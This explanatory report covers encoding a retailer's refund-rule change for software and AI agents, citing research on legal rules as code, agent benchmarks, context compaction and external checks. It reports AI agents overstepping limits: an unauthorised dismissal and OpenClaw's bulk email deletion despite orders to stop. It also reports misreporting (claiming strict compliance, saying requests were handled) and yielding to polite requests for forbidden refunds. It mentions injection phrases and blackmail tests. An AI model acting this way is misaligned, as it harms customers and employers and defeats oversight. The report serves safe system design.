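Whoever wrote the email shortened the board's "purchases made from 1 March" to "From 1 March", which left it unclear whether the new rule covered a coat bought in February but returned in March. A shop assistant can ask somebody when a customer brings in such a coat, but the programmer who owns the refund engine has to decide in advance.

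### The elements of a complete rule

A rule that a machine can apply needs at least the seven elements below. Most of them are missing from both the email and the board's decision, so someone with the board's authority has to supply them.

| Element | The refund rule as a specification |
|---|---|
| Who and what it covers | All purchases by private customers, in shops or online. Faulty goods and business orders have their own policies |
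| Threshold | The customer asks for a refund no later than day 30. The day she pays is day 0. The day she first asks counts, even if the parcel arrives later |
| Exceptions | If the order record or a gift receipt identifies the item as a gift, a request from day 31 to day 60 goes to a manager, who approves or refuses it and records why |
| Effective date | Purchases that customers pay for on or after 1 March |
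| Cases already under way | Earlier purchases keep the 60-day window, whenever the customer asks. An exchanged item keeps the date of the original purchase |
| What it replaces | The 60-day limit in the returns policy and in all six systems, for purchases from 1 March only. The loyalty scheme releases points for these purchases on day 31 |
| Cases it does not cover | The system makes no decision and sends the request to the head of customer service, who answers within two working days |

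Some ordinary cases show the difference.

| Case | Under the email | Under the specification |
|---|---|---|
| A customer buys a coat on 20 February and asks for a refund on 10 April, day 49 | Unclear whether 1 March refers to the purchase or the request | Approve |
| She orders online on 27 February, receives the parcel on 3 March and asks on 15 April | Unclear whether the order or the delivery counts as the purchase | Approve, because she paid in February |
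| She buys on 5 March and asks on day 29, but her parcel arrives on day 34 | Unclear which day counts | Approve |
| She buys on 10 March, exchanges the coat for another size on 25 March and asks for a refund on 15 April | Unclear whether the exchange restarts the clock | Refuse, because it is day 36 |
| Someone returns a gift on day 45 with a gift receipt | A manager may approve it, but a machine has no instruction to involve one | Send to a manager |
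| She buys in March, but her receipt still promises 60 days, and she asks on day 40 | Unclear | Not covered, so send to the head of customer service |

The specification doesn't cover the old receipts either, but it includes an instruction for cases it leaves out. That instruction is especially important for the email agent, because AI agents sometimes make up a rule when they can't find one.

Writing everything out also exposes conflicts between systems. The loyalty scheme would release a gift's points on day 31, but a manager could still refund the gift on day 45. Someone at the retailer has to decide whether that is acceptable.

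Exceptions to exceptions need particular care. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested language models on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on certifying spacecraft, and all seven errors rejected an applicant who qualified. A prompt that targeted the problem cut those errors to four but added 20 wrongful approvals. By April, most of the original errors had disappeared under the same model name. Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells an alternative, and newer models have since come out, so the exact scores matter less than how quickly they changed. Writing each combination of conditions on its own line with its own outcome is safer than nesting one "unless" inside another.

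### Old rules that still apply

A rule that is no longer in force can still apply to events that happened while it was, so the effective date alone does not determine which rule governs a case. Legal theorists distinguish between a rule being in force and being applicable to particular facts.

Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, measured the effect of leaving a transitional provision out of a program that applies legal rules. In 2015 South Korea introduced new size limits for small and medium enterprises, a status that brings tax, procurement and financing benefits. A transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep the status until 31 March 2018. The provision is in the addenda at the end of a decree, so a programmer who reads only the main text will miss it. Bae wrote the rules as a program and compared its results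 with listed companies' self-reported status. Adding the transitional provision raised the program's agreement with the reports for 2015 to 2017 from 83–86% to 89–90%.

By contrast, applying the higher 2025 size limits to all earlier years changed the size test's agreement by only half a percentage point. The reports are self-assessments and contain errors, but in this case programming the transition mattered more than updating the size limits.

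AI agents face the same problem when they search document stores. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 long customer-service tasks based on the procedures of a large payments company. The agent can search 789 documents, including current and historical rules with the periods when each applies. In one example, an expired insurance policy may still cover an incident that happened before it ended. An agent that always chose the newest document could wrongly reject a claim for that incident.

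Claude Opus 5 completed 64.0% of the tasks without breaking a requirement, and GPT-6 Sol completed 61.3%. The tasks also involve approvals, deadlines and minimum balances, so these scores don't isolate the problem of expired rules. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate rose from 43.3% to 50.0% when Zhao and colleagues gave it the documents that applied, and to 70.0% when they instead gave it everything the customer knew at the start. A refund agent may therefore have more trouble learning when the customer paid than finding the right policy. A good specification therefore also names the record that holds each fact.

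The retailer has to keep the 60-day rule in the document store after 1 March, with a note that it covers only purchases made before that date.

### When the text differs from the intention

An agent can follow a written rule exactly and still do something that nobody wanted. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the written policy from the required policy, which is what the organisation intends. In one of its cases, a shop lets customers exchange an item for a different option of the same product, such as another colour. A customer with a broken chair wants an identical chair, and the agent refuses because nobody wrote an exception for defects.

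Other gaps come from loose wording. An airline's policy mentions compensation for passengers who complain about a delay and want to change or cancel their booking, so the agent denies compensation to delayed passengers who keep their booking. The airline's insurance clause mentions health and weather as examples of reasons for a refund, but the agent treats them as a complete list.

Choi and colleagues wrote 21 airline cases around such gaps. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 1% of attempts when given only the written policy, and in 90% when a person had written a clarification. In their system, PolicyBank, a second model reviews each test run and rewrites the agent's notes on the rule. PolicyBank reached 74% when a developer explained what the agent should have done, but 31% when the developer only marked the result right or wrong.

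The 1% does not measure how common such gaps are, because the researchers built their cases from tasks that four leading models had consistently failed. They also inferred the "intended" policies from answers in an existing test that contradicted the test's own policy documents, and others had treated those answers as labelling mistakes. The finding that one clear sentence repairs most of these failures is better supported. But a correction can go too far. After learning that the insurance covered more than health and weather, the agent also allowed an ineligible passenger to cancel by choice, and it needed another correction.

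For the retailer, this means testing the email agent on invented cases in February and having someone who knows what the board intended explain why each wrong answer is wrong. These explanations should go in the specification, because the owners of the other five systems will never see them if they stay in the agent's saved memory.

### Rules that leave the decision to a person

The gift exception, like the Australian change from "must" to "may", requires a judgement rather than a new value. A system can either stop until a person decides or apply a fixed test set by someone with the authority to do so.

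The retailer's board may choose either, and could give every gift 60 days. A government agency usually can't replace discretion that the legislature gave to the agency's officials, and lawyers disagree about how much of that discretion a machine may exercise.

On one view, discretion requires a human mind. Since 2017 Germany's general law on administrative procedure has allowed fully automated decisions only where a legal provision permits them and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. In *Pintarich*, an Australian tax case from 2018, two of three federal appeal judges held that a computer-generated letter about a taxpayer's debt did not contain a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. The third judge dissented, arguing that the law would have to adapt to automated decisions.

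Others hold that a legislature can let a program make the decision if the law expressly says so. Australia's social security law treats the decisions of an authorised program as those of the department's secretary. European data protection law generally gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by machines, but allows exceptions, including when a law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests.

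Express permission settles who made the decision, but not whether anyone considered the person's circumstances. Courts in common-law countries have long objected to officials who apply a fixed policy without looking at the individual case. A program that cancels a person's payment whenever they miss an appointment would be doing the same, with or without permission.

German hospitals must perform a minimum number of certain procedures. Health insurers decide whether a hospital below the minimum may continue performing them, partly by asking whether there are "justified substantial doubts". In Bae's data, which cover four years of decisions, the share of these hospitals allowed to continue rose from 34% to 64%. A program that only compared the number of procedures with the minimum could not have reproduced these decisions.

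Software can still do much of the work around a human decision. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) presents a program for a Dutch insolvency rule on transactions that harm creditors. Its designers wrote the fixed logic by hand, and a language model interprets the vague terms using past judgments. An agency could keep this structure and have an official interpret the terms instead. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes checking the structure of legal reasoning, for example whether a balancing test covers every right at stake.

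In the same way, the refund engine could show the manager the order record and keep a gift case open until she enters a reason. If a tenth of the 240 daily late requests are gifts, managers will have 24 such cases to decide each day, and someone has to set aside time for them to do it.

### Publishing rules as code

Six owners who translate the refund rule separately may produce slightly different versions. Rules as code is an attempt to avoid this by publishing the text of a law together with an official version that computers can run.

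*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces the practice of writing rules as code to a New Zealand programme that began in 2018. In 2020, the Australian state of New South Wales turned its Community Gaming Regulation, which covers raffles and similar games, into code, and the state's consumer agency used that code to build a compliance tool. Most projects elsewhere are still pilots and mainly cover prescriptive rules, such as those for benefit eligibility and tax calculation.

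Researchers on a French project got clearer results when they wrote the country's family benefit rules in Catala, a programming language designed for law. According to Bae, their program matched the official benefits simulator and exposed a rule missing from OpenFisca, another coded version of French law. Mlang, a separate tool for French income tax, passed all 476 usable tests that the tax administration's lawyers wrote for 2018.

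Even if the code matches the current rule, the next change can still go wrong. The people who draft an amendment have to update the code along with the text, and each agency then has to install the new version. American benefit agencies are far from doing this. In 2025 none of them published its eligibility code as open source, according to Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, and one state official described updating old systems as "a scramble".

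### Language models as translators

Coding a law by hand takes scarce skills, so researchers have tried using language models instead. In the Digital Government Hub experiments, which ran from mid-2024 to early 2025, GPT-4o was asked to fill in a template of SNAP rules for three states. It got none of the income and asset limits right from its training alone, but it got all of them right, and most of the other rules too, when given the states' policy documents.

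Turning a rule into a working program was harder. The researchers gave GPT-4o an excerpt from Georgia's manual about which SNAP applicants must register for work, and prompted it in three ways. Detailed instructions produced a partly correct program, brief ones produced an incorrect program, and a chain of smaller steps produced one that did not run.

Code that misstates a rule can still run, which makes the mistake harder to notice than if the program had failed. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four rules that a model from January 2024 translated into code. Three of the translations ran and looked plausible but were wrong. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), models turned legal reasoning problems into code for a logic solver. All of Claude's code was usable, but 25.5% of its answers were incorrect. *Executable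 Governance for AI* (2025) warns that its own system for translating policies may produce incomplete rules from ambiguous text and may not capture time limits, which make up most of the refund rule.

Newer models do much better, at least by one measure. In November 2026, Bae had Gemini 3.8 Flash write programs for the Korean enterprise rule. When the model received exactly the provisions it needed, its programs disagreed with Bae's reading of the law in about 1% of cases. They disagreed with the companies' reports in 11% of cases, as did the program Bae had written by hand. Checking the model only against Bae's reading would not have revealed this second disagreement, a good part of which is probably due to missing data on company ownership.

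The text given to a model can matter more than the choice of model. For companies under the transitional provision, programs written by Claude Opus 5.5 matched 94% of the 2015 reports when the model had received the whole law, including that provision, but only 35% when it had received just the main articles and the size limits. A retailer that pasted its staff email into the same model could expect similar trouble with February purchases.

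### One reading among several

A common objection to rules as code is that a program fixes one interpretation of a law before any court has considered it. Coders do disagree about how to translate a law. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. They matched exactly on at most 10% of the terms and on none of the rules. Even when different wording with the same meaning counted as a match, they agreed on only about 3% of the rules. They diverged less once they had agreed on the key terms, so it makes sense to write a shared list of definitions first.

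The objection is sound, but it applies to every program that decides cases under a law, including the Dutch student-grant software. Publishing the code lets others see the programmer's choice and challenge it. The text of the law should still prevail wherever the code conflicts with it, because otherwise the programmer has in effect amended the law.

Comparing several translations of a rule can reveal choices that their writers didn't know they had made. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models turn ten EU provisions into decision trees, then used a solver to find cases on which two trees gave different answers. Trees with similar structures still differed on many cases. The models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act bans a system that sorts people by race from biometric data for law enforcement, a question on which legal commentators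 also disagree. Vernie and Grabmair turned such disagreements into short factual scenarios, which a lawyer can judge without reading code.

Records of past decisions can also help. One sentence in the Korean transitional provision leaves it unclear whether companies got a further three years' grace after March 2018. Bae found 189 annual reports for which the two readings gave different answers. The companies' statements fitted the stricter reading in 130 reports and the more generous one in 59. The reports are evidence of how companies understood the provision, but only a court or the legislature could settle its meaning.

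The retailer can use this method with little effort. Two programmers separately code the refund rule from the same specification, then run both programs on a month of old requests, about 60,000, with the dates moved forward. If the programs disagree on 40 requests, someone with the board's authority can read all 40 before 1 March.

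## Placing the new rule in an AI agent

The customer service manager, who owns the email agent, now has a full specification of the refund rule and must put it somewhere the agent will use it. The refund engine's programmer has little choice about where to put the rule, because the engine looks up the window in one place. An AI agent can get a rule in at least five ways, which differ in how much work an update takes and in how they fail.

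| Place | How the rule reaches a decision | What an update takes | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The model receives the text with every task | Someone edits the text, and the next task uses it | An old line stays in and outweighs newer information |
| Document store | The agent searches for the rule and reads what it finds | Someone replaces the document, withdraws old copies and refreshes the search index | The search returns an old draft, or half of the rule |
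| Compiled notes: a short, current summary of the rules | The agent opens the note on the topic | Someone rewrites the note from the source documents at each change | The writer misses something, and every case inherits the mistake |
| Saved memory | The software adds the agent's notes from earlier cases | Someone finds each note and corrects it | Nobody knows that the note exists |
| External check: ordinary code outside the model that blocks forbidden actions | The code tests what the agent proposes before it happens | Someone changes a value or the code, then tests it | The code covers only the actions and facts its programmer thought of |

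Retraining the model is also possible, but it suits general tendencies better than a number of days.

### Searching the documents or summarising them first

The most direct comparison of these places is Context2Agent Bench, the customer-support test by Devanathan and colleagues. A coding model, called the builder, reads a fictional company's documents, chats and sample tickets and writes a support agent, which then answers simulated customers using only what the builder saved for it. The company then changes some of its policies by editing, adding and archiving pages without listing the changes, and the builder has to update the agent. Two of the three fictional settings have six policy stages, one for the first build and five for updates. In the third, the policies stay the same, but the documents may be incomplete, contradictory or buried among irrelevant ones.

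The test has 668 tickets. A program marks a ticket as successful only if every field, label and payment in the ticketing system matches what the policy requires. The 15,571 conversations came from 50 runs by seven builder models. All the finished agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the differences between them came from what the builders had written and how they had stored it.

The results on storage come from Skyway Air, a fictional airline with more than 10,000 documents and chats, few of which contain customer-support rules. Six builders each made six versions of the agent, one for each design. Each call to the model could hold only about 48,000 characters, so the agent couldn't receive all the documents and chats at once. The table gives the share of tickets that succeeded.

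| Design | New rule | Unchanged rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled into a network of linked facts | 59% | 53% | 55% |
| Compiled notes that the agent opens with file commands | 57% | 56% | 51% |
| Compiled prompts that the software loads as needed | 57% | 54% | 51% |
| Compiled notes behind a search index | 49% | 45% | 46% |
| Original documents that the agent opens with file commands | 56% | 52% | 45% |
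| Original documents behind a search index | 47% | 41% | 34% |

Agents working from the original documents scored 11 to 13 points lower on changed rules than on new ones. With compiled material, the drop was 3 to 7 points before rounding. A new rule has only one version, but after a change the original documents contain both the old and new versions, and the agent has to work out on every ticket which is current. A builder that rewrites a note has to work this out only once.

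The tickets in the three columns differ, so some of the drop could come from harder questions. It therefore helps to compare changed with unchanged rules as well. Both designs with original documents did 7 points worse on the changed rules than on the unchanged ones, while the compiled designs ranged from 5 points worse to 2 points better. Compiling helps, but it doesn't make an agent reliable, since even the best design failed 45% of the tickets on changed rules. Devanathan and colleagues also ran each combination of builder and design only once.

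The agent's search method mattered about as much. Replacing a search index with ordinary file commands raised success by 9 to 10 points for both original documents and compiled notes. An index splits documents into passages and returns the ones that resemble the question, so the agent may get a passage without the heading that marks it as a draft. If the agent opens the whole page instead, it can check for the word "draft" first.

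Compiled notes cost more to build and update, but agents using them cost less than half as much per ticket as agents reading the original documents. The savings covered the extra cost after roughly 80 tickets. If the retailer's email agent handles 350 refund requests a day, it would pass 80 on the first day.

The builders received a guide to writing notes, which a human author could use equally well. Each note covers one topic and names its sources. The author copies numbers and names exactly. When a source contradicts an existing note, the author decides which is current and writes that down. An index lists every note with a one-line summary. After each change, someone looks for notes that still contain the old value.

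When a builder compiles the rules into a note, the agent depends on that builder to find them all. One builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, selected changed documents by modification date and missed the newly added files, and its agent's results dropped sharply. Another, from DeepSeek, treated the company's internal chats as distractions. An agent that read the original documents would still have had a chance of finding those rules. But compiling makes review possible, because a person can check a one-page note against the specification before it goes live but can't check 350 searches a day.

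On one hotel-refund ticket, agents that held three or four outdated versions of the rule passed all 14 attempts. But among tickets for which the agent had every rule it needed, success fell from about 70% to about a third once six or more outdated versions had accumulated. The tickets with six or more may also have been harder in other ways, and Devanathan and colleagues did not trace which outdated version, if any, misled the agent. Deleting outdated versions is still worthwhile because it takes little effort compared with the harm they might do.

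### Agents that have the right rule and break it

Storage can solve only part of the problem, because in most failures the agent already had the rule it needed. At Skyway Air, about a third of failures each came from missing rules, customer details the agent never asked for, and mistakes in applying the policy.

When simulated customers who weren't entitled to money politely asked for an exception, for instance to a 72-hour cancellation rule, about nine in ten agents paid, even when they had the rule that forbade it. No agent paid the $500 credit demanded by a message that posed as a system override. GPT-5.6 Sol evidently detected the obvious trick but usually granted ordinary requests. Most of the few agents that refused the polite requests had to work through a checklist of conditions before paying. From April, the refund agent will get the same kind of polite request on day 45.

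Agents also filled gaps in the rules with whatever they could find. In the third setting, Devanathan and colleagues removed the clause naming the team that handles requests for audit-log exports. The right response was to leave the field alone or pass the ticket to a person. Agents from six of the seven builders failed every one of these tickets. They sent the requests to a team named only in a note marked as no longer applicable, and told the customers that the requests were being handled. Deleting decisive clauses lowered a typical builder's score by 15 points, far more than scattering complete rules over several pages did. The refund specification's line about cases it doesn't cover therefore needs to be right beside the rule.

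Agents also have trouble following longer policies. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) gave agents 65 office tasks governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. They changed names, limits and deadlines in each handbook so that a model couldn't answer from memory. Programs checked about 13 conditions per task, including that the agent had done nothing the handbook forbade. In July 2026, the best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every condition in 36.2% of attempts. Newer models do better. In late November, Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were tied at 52.3% in the rankings on the *DAYJOB* page of Surge AI, the company that built the test.

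Strict scoring makes agents look worse at individual rules than they are. With an average of 12.7 conditions per task, an agent that met each one independently 92.3% of the time would pass about 36% of tasks. At 95%, it would pass 52%. The improvement since July could therefore be less than three percentage points per condition. But the missed condition was often an approval or a limit, and missing those costs money.

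In one task, the handbook let only two named people authorise a dismissal, but a vice president who was not one of them ordered one by email. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every attempt that Panavas and colleagues examined. In one attempt, it searched for an authorisation from the two people, found none, and went ahead. In another task, laboratory results were valid for six months, and the one on file was a day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the case to the insurer without opening the result, then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. A refund request on day 31 would test the email agent in the same way.

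### Instructions outweigh what the agent finds

The vice president's email overrode the handbook, but written instructions can also be too strong. Xu and Wu built 40 small programming projects in which the agents' instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, a file might specify one format for amounts of money when every module stored them in a different one. Two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, each added a feature to every project four times, twice with an extra sentence in the user's own instructions and twice without, for 320 runs in all.

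Without the extra sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the stale file and 4.2% followed the code. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed. The extra sentence was an instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" wherever documentation differed from the code, and to report each difference. With it, 91.4% of choices followed the code, and Codex CLI no longer rewrote working code to match the file.

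Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two kinds of text reach the model. The agent's software delivers the instruction file as an instruction, and Claude Code adds a statement that the file overrides default behaviour. The model sees the code only when the agent opens a file, and then as tool output. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output because anyone can hide a line such as "ignore your previous instructions" in a web page or an email and hijack an agent that obeys it. The same training leads the model to follow an outdated line in an instruction file over the up-to-date code. The extra sentence works because it is also an instruction, and the only one that covers a conflict between the file and the code.

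The results fit this account but don't prove it. Xu and Wu didn't test the same stale line as tool output, and a model that follows explicit commands over examples would behave in much the same way. Their account may also explain the dismissal. The agent had to open the handbook with a tool, just as it opened the vice president's email, so the policy may have ranked no higher than the email that violated it.

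If this holds for refunds, the worst arrangement is to put the new rule in the document store and leave the old one in the standing instructions. The agent would find the 30-day policy, perhaps mention it, and still approve refunds on day 45. Someone has to delete the old line from the standing instructions before a correction elsewhere can be expected to work.

Copying Xu and Wu's sentence into the refund agent's instructions would be a mistake. The sentence suits descriptions of current practice, such as "We use this format for money", because an agent can check them against the code. But a new rule is meant to differ from existing practice. On 1 March, every past refund in the retailer's database follows the old 60-day window, so an agent told to prefer practice over documents could conclude from last month's decisions that the new policy is a mistake. Australia's employment department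 made roughly this error when it read "may" as a description of what officials already did.

A text is a rule if practice ought to change when the two disagree. If the text ought to change instead, it is a description, and practice should take precedence. For refunds, the manager could write that the policy in force on the purchase date decides the window, even when past refunds, saved notes or colleagues' emails conflict with it. Nobody has tested that sentence, so she should try it on invented cases first. She should certainly keep the second half of Xu and Wu's sentence. With it, both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs, whereas Codex CLI had mentioned one in only 2 of 80 runs without it. Each report identifies an outdated line that somebody can remove.

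### Rules that disappear during a long task

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. When a long task approaches the limit, the agent's software usually has a model summarise the work so far, discards the history and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule, the agent no longer has it.

In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted emails in bulk from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, and ignored her orders to stop. She had asked it to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she agreed. According to Fortune (2026), the same workflow had run on a test inbox for weeks. In a post that the blogger Willison reproduced, Yue wrote that her real inbox was so big that it "triggered compaction", during which the agent lost her instruction. She wasn't certain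 this was the whole story. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, and might have missed something.

Her explanation is plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a similar inbox and the same kind of instruction. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything without permission before compaction, but it did in 30 of them afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. When the user's next message repeated the instruction, the agent still made unauthorised deletions in 13 sessions.

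Estimates of how often rules get lost vary widely. In the main tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that 81% survived in 44 real coding sessions. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models and added a single instruction to a long, unrelated history, so the higher figure is probably closer to what a company with a leading model would see, at least after one summary.

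The loss rate also varied by type of instruction, which matters for refunds. In the real sessions, summaries lost 6% of the users' requirements about what to build, but about 36% of their instructions on how to work or what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a prohibition. The losses also accumulate, because models write each summary from the previous one and a lost rule doesn't come back. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, nearly one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints.

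Where the rule is stored makes a large difference to how often agents break it. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) put the same rules in four places, had the software shorten the history, and measured how much more often agents then broke them.

| Where the rule was | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| The system message, which the software keeps in full | 0 points |
| Saved memory | 45 points |
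| An instruction in the user's message | 50 points |
| The output of a tool, such as a document the agent had opened | 33 points |

This part of Chen's study covered three models and five tasks, so the ranking of the last three places may not hold elsewhere. Their contrast with the system message is much clearer. In the wider study, violations rose by 50 points for an organisation's own rules, such as a $100 spending limit, and by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not destroying a live database. A model's training gives it reasons to follow general safety norms even when the summary omits them, but the model would not have learned from training that this retailer allows 30 days.

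The solution is to keep the rule out of the summary. Wang and colleagues had a program store such instructions separately and add them back after each compaction, which preserved more than 90% of them. Chen's version reduced violations to zero and added only a few dozen words. The program must fetch the current text each time, or it will restore an outdated version when the rule changes while the agent is working. For most refunds, it is easier for the retailer to start a new session for each request so that the history stays short.

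Saved memory is a poor place to store rules. A rule kept there can be left out of a summary, or it may survive but be out of date. Nakayashiki's models mostly obeyed a withdrawn prohibition they found in their notes, and *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* cites other research in which agents struggled to recognise outdated facts in their memory. Memory is better suited to facts about a case, such as a customer's promise to send a photo of her gift receipt.

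### Checks outside the model

All of these places rely on the model to apply the rule. With an external check, ordinary code applies it instead. The agent proposes a refund, the code compares it with the rule, and the payment goes through only if the code allows it.

In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested such checks on refunds. They work for a company that sells such checks, and they used a simulation of its product. In one test, a user demanded an immediate refund of $1,200, although anything above $500 needed a person's approval. Agents with only general instructions and no enforced limit paid a refund in 54 of 60 runs. When the software enforced the limit, no refund above $500 went through.

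The agents in the second group tried to exceed the limit only once, so most of the improvement must have come from the clearer instructions they received along with the limit. Another group, which had specialised instructions but no enforced limit, handled 57 of 60 runs correctly. The limit is still worth having for the occasional run in which the instructions fail.

A second test better isolates the effect of the check. All the agents could read the company's policy, which required them to offer a free extension and then a service credit before paying any refund. Without a check, agents with general instructions paid too early in 9 of 30 runs. With code that rejected a refund until the earlier steps were on record, none did. The code blocked a payment in eight runs, and in six of those the agent went back and finished properly. Runs that succeeded in every respect rose from 20 to 27. In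 the company's own product, the same check stopped the early payments but didn't raise overall success, which went from 25 runs to 24.

Research on coding agents also supports enforcing rules in code rather than relying on written instructions. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, a six-week study of one person's files, cites a system called ContextCov that turned written instructions into automatic checks and raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%. The study's own experiment retested five old mistakes with and without the fix for each. Only one came back without its fix, when the agent failed to update a number that appeared in several documents. A program that compared the numbers caught this mistake every time. A written rule against overlong time estimates made no difference to an older model. The results are only suggestive because each condition had three runs, but they fit the advice of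 Panavas and colleagues to enforce hard limits outside the model.

Code can enforce only what its programmer wrote. In nine runs of the $1,200 test with an enforced limit, the agent paid out $500 without the customer agreeing to accept that amount instead. The code allowed these payments because they were within the limit. A check on payments also can't catch a refund that the agent wrongly refuses, since there is no payment to check, so it would not protect the retailer's customers who bought in February.

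The check is another copy of the rule, so it can also become outdated. If it still allows 60 days in April, it will pass refunds that the new 30-day limit should block, while everyone assumes that the limit is being enforced. If someone enters 30 days without a start date, the check will block customers who are still entitled to 60. The check also needs to take the purchase date from the order record, because if the agent supplied a date it had misread, the check would use the wrong date.

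### A place for each part of the refund rule

The refund rule consists of a calculation and several judgements, which should be handled separately. Code should count the days from the purchase date. The refund engine already does this, so the email agent should call the engine instead of keeping its own version of the calculation. The agent sends the order number and the date of the customer's first request, and the engine returns "refund", "refuse" or "send to a manager". The best builders in Context2Agent Bench also moved date calculations into code and left the interpretation of customers' messages to the model.

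The payment system should then accept a refund from the agent only if the engine has approved it. The agent should also need the engine's approval to refuse a refund. These checks protect both the February customers and the retailer's money. Even if a customer persuades the agent with a polite email on day 45, the payment won't go through.

The standing instructions should hold the rest, in a paragraph short enough to send with every task. It would tell the agent to

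- take the window only from the engine, and never from past refunds, saved notes or a colleague's email
- ask whether the item was a gift if the order record doesn't show it
- repeat the order back to the customer before paying or refusing
- send anything the specification doesn't cover to the head of customer service, and report any conflicting rule it comes across.

The point about repeating the order comes from the simulated customers who gave a wrong detail and corrected it in their next message. Agents often acted before the correction arrived, and their success rate on those tickets was less than half their rate with plain, cooperative customers.

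The paragraph doesn't state the number of days, so a later change from 30 days to 21 would need no edit to the agent. If a customer asks how long she has, the agent can send her purchase date to the engine and pass on the answer. When the engine is unavailable, the request has to wait or go to staff, which is slower but much safer than letting the agent guess.

The full returns policy stays in the document store for staff, but the agent shouldn't search it. For rarer questions, such as faulty goods or business orders, the agent can open compiled notes that the manager has checked against the policy. Saved memory should hold facts about customers and their cases, and the manager should delete any note in it that mentions a refund window.

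Nobody has tested this combination as a whole, and it depends on a programmer connecting the agent to the engine before 1 March. If that can't be done in time, the manager can put both windows, with their dates, into the standing instructions and delete every other copy the agent can reach. As a crude check until the connection is ready, a member of staff can review any refund or refusal that the agent proposes after day 30 before it takes effect. If the email agent handles a quarter of the 168 late requests that machines decide each day, staff would review 42 cases a day.

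## Changing behaviour that a developer has trained into a model

Even if the email agent takes the refund window from the engine, it may still lean towards saying yes to polite customers because of how its model was trained. Only the model's developer, not the retailer, can edit it, and AI developers also have trouble getting their own policy changes into their models.

### Two policies written for AI models

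OpenAI's policy is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, first published in 2024. It covers, for example, whose instructions take priority when two conflict. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and people from many departments approve the final text. The company's *Model Release Notes* list four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026. A fifth, which OpenAI announced on 29 October in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganised the document around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent.

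Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a 20,000-word text published in January that the company uses to train its Claude models. Askell, who heads Anthropic's work on personality alignment, discusses this use in an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). Anthropic expects to keep revising the constitution, but some of its specialised models don't fully fit it, so a revision would not necessarily apply to everything the company makes.

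OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people and does not explain in it how the behaviour is trained. Somebody then has to turn each revised passage into training material. Anthropic writes its constitution mainly for Claude, which uses it to generate training material, including documents about the constitution, sample conversations and rankings of possible replies. A new paragraph can therefore go into the next round of training fairly directly. But editing either document does not by itself change the company's models.

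### How a revision takes effect

Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large collection of documents. They then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. After release, the model does not change until someone trains it again, so a developer in a hurry may change part of the surrounding system instead.

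| Route | What the developer changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The standing instructions that the developer adds to each conversation | On 22 January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational this way |
| Separate software | A filter that blocks some content, or a router that chooses which model answers | In 2025, OpenAI's router sent conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models |
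| Further training | The existing model | On 3 October 2025, OpenAI began releasing a GPT-5 Instant trained to respond better to distress |
| New model | The whole model | Anthropic's tests found blackmail in Claude 4, released in May 2025. Most of the resulting changes to its safety training were in Claude Opus 4.5, released that November |

A developer can change a system prompt within hours, while the repair in the last row took about six months. The dates for further training are less informative because OpenAI gave the release date but not the date it decided on the change.

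Sometimes a developer updates the written policy after changing the model. OpenAI extended the Model Spec's guidance on self-harm to cover delusions and mania on 27 October 2025, 24 days after it began releasing the retrained GPT-5 Instant. The two changes don't overlap exactly, but the revision seems partly to have recorded work already under way. OpenAI usually aims to keep the Model Spec between zero and three months ahead of its models' behaviour.

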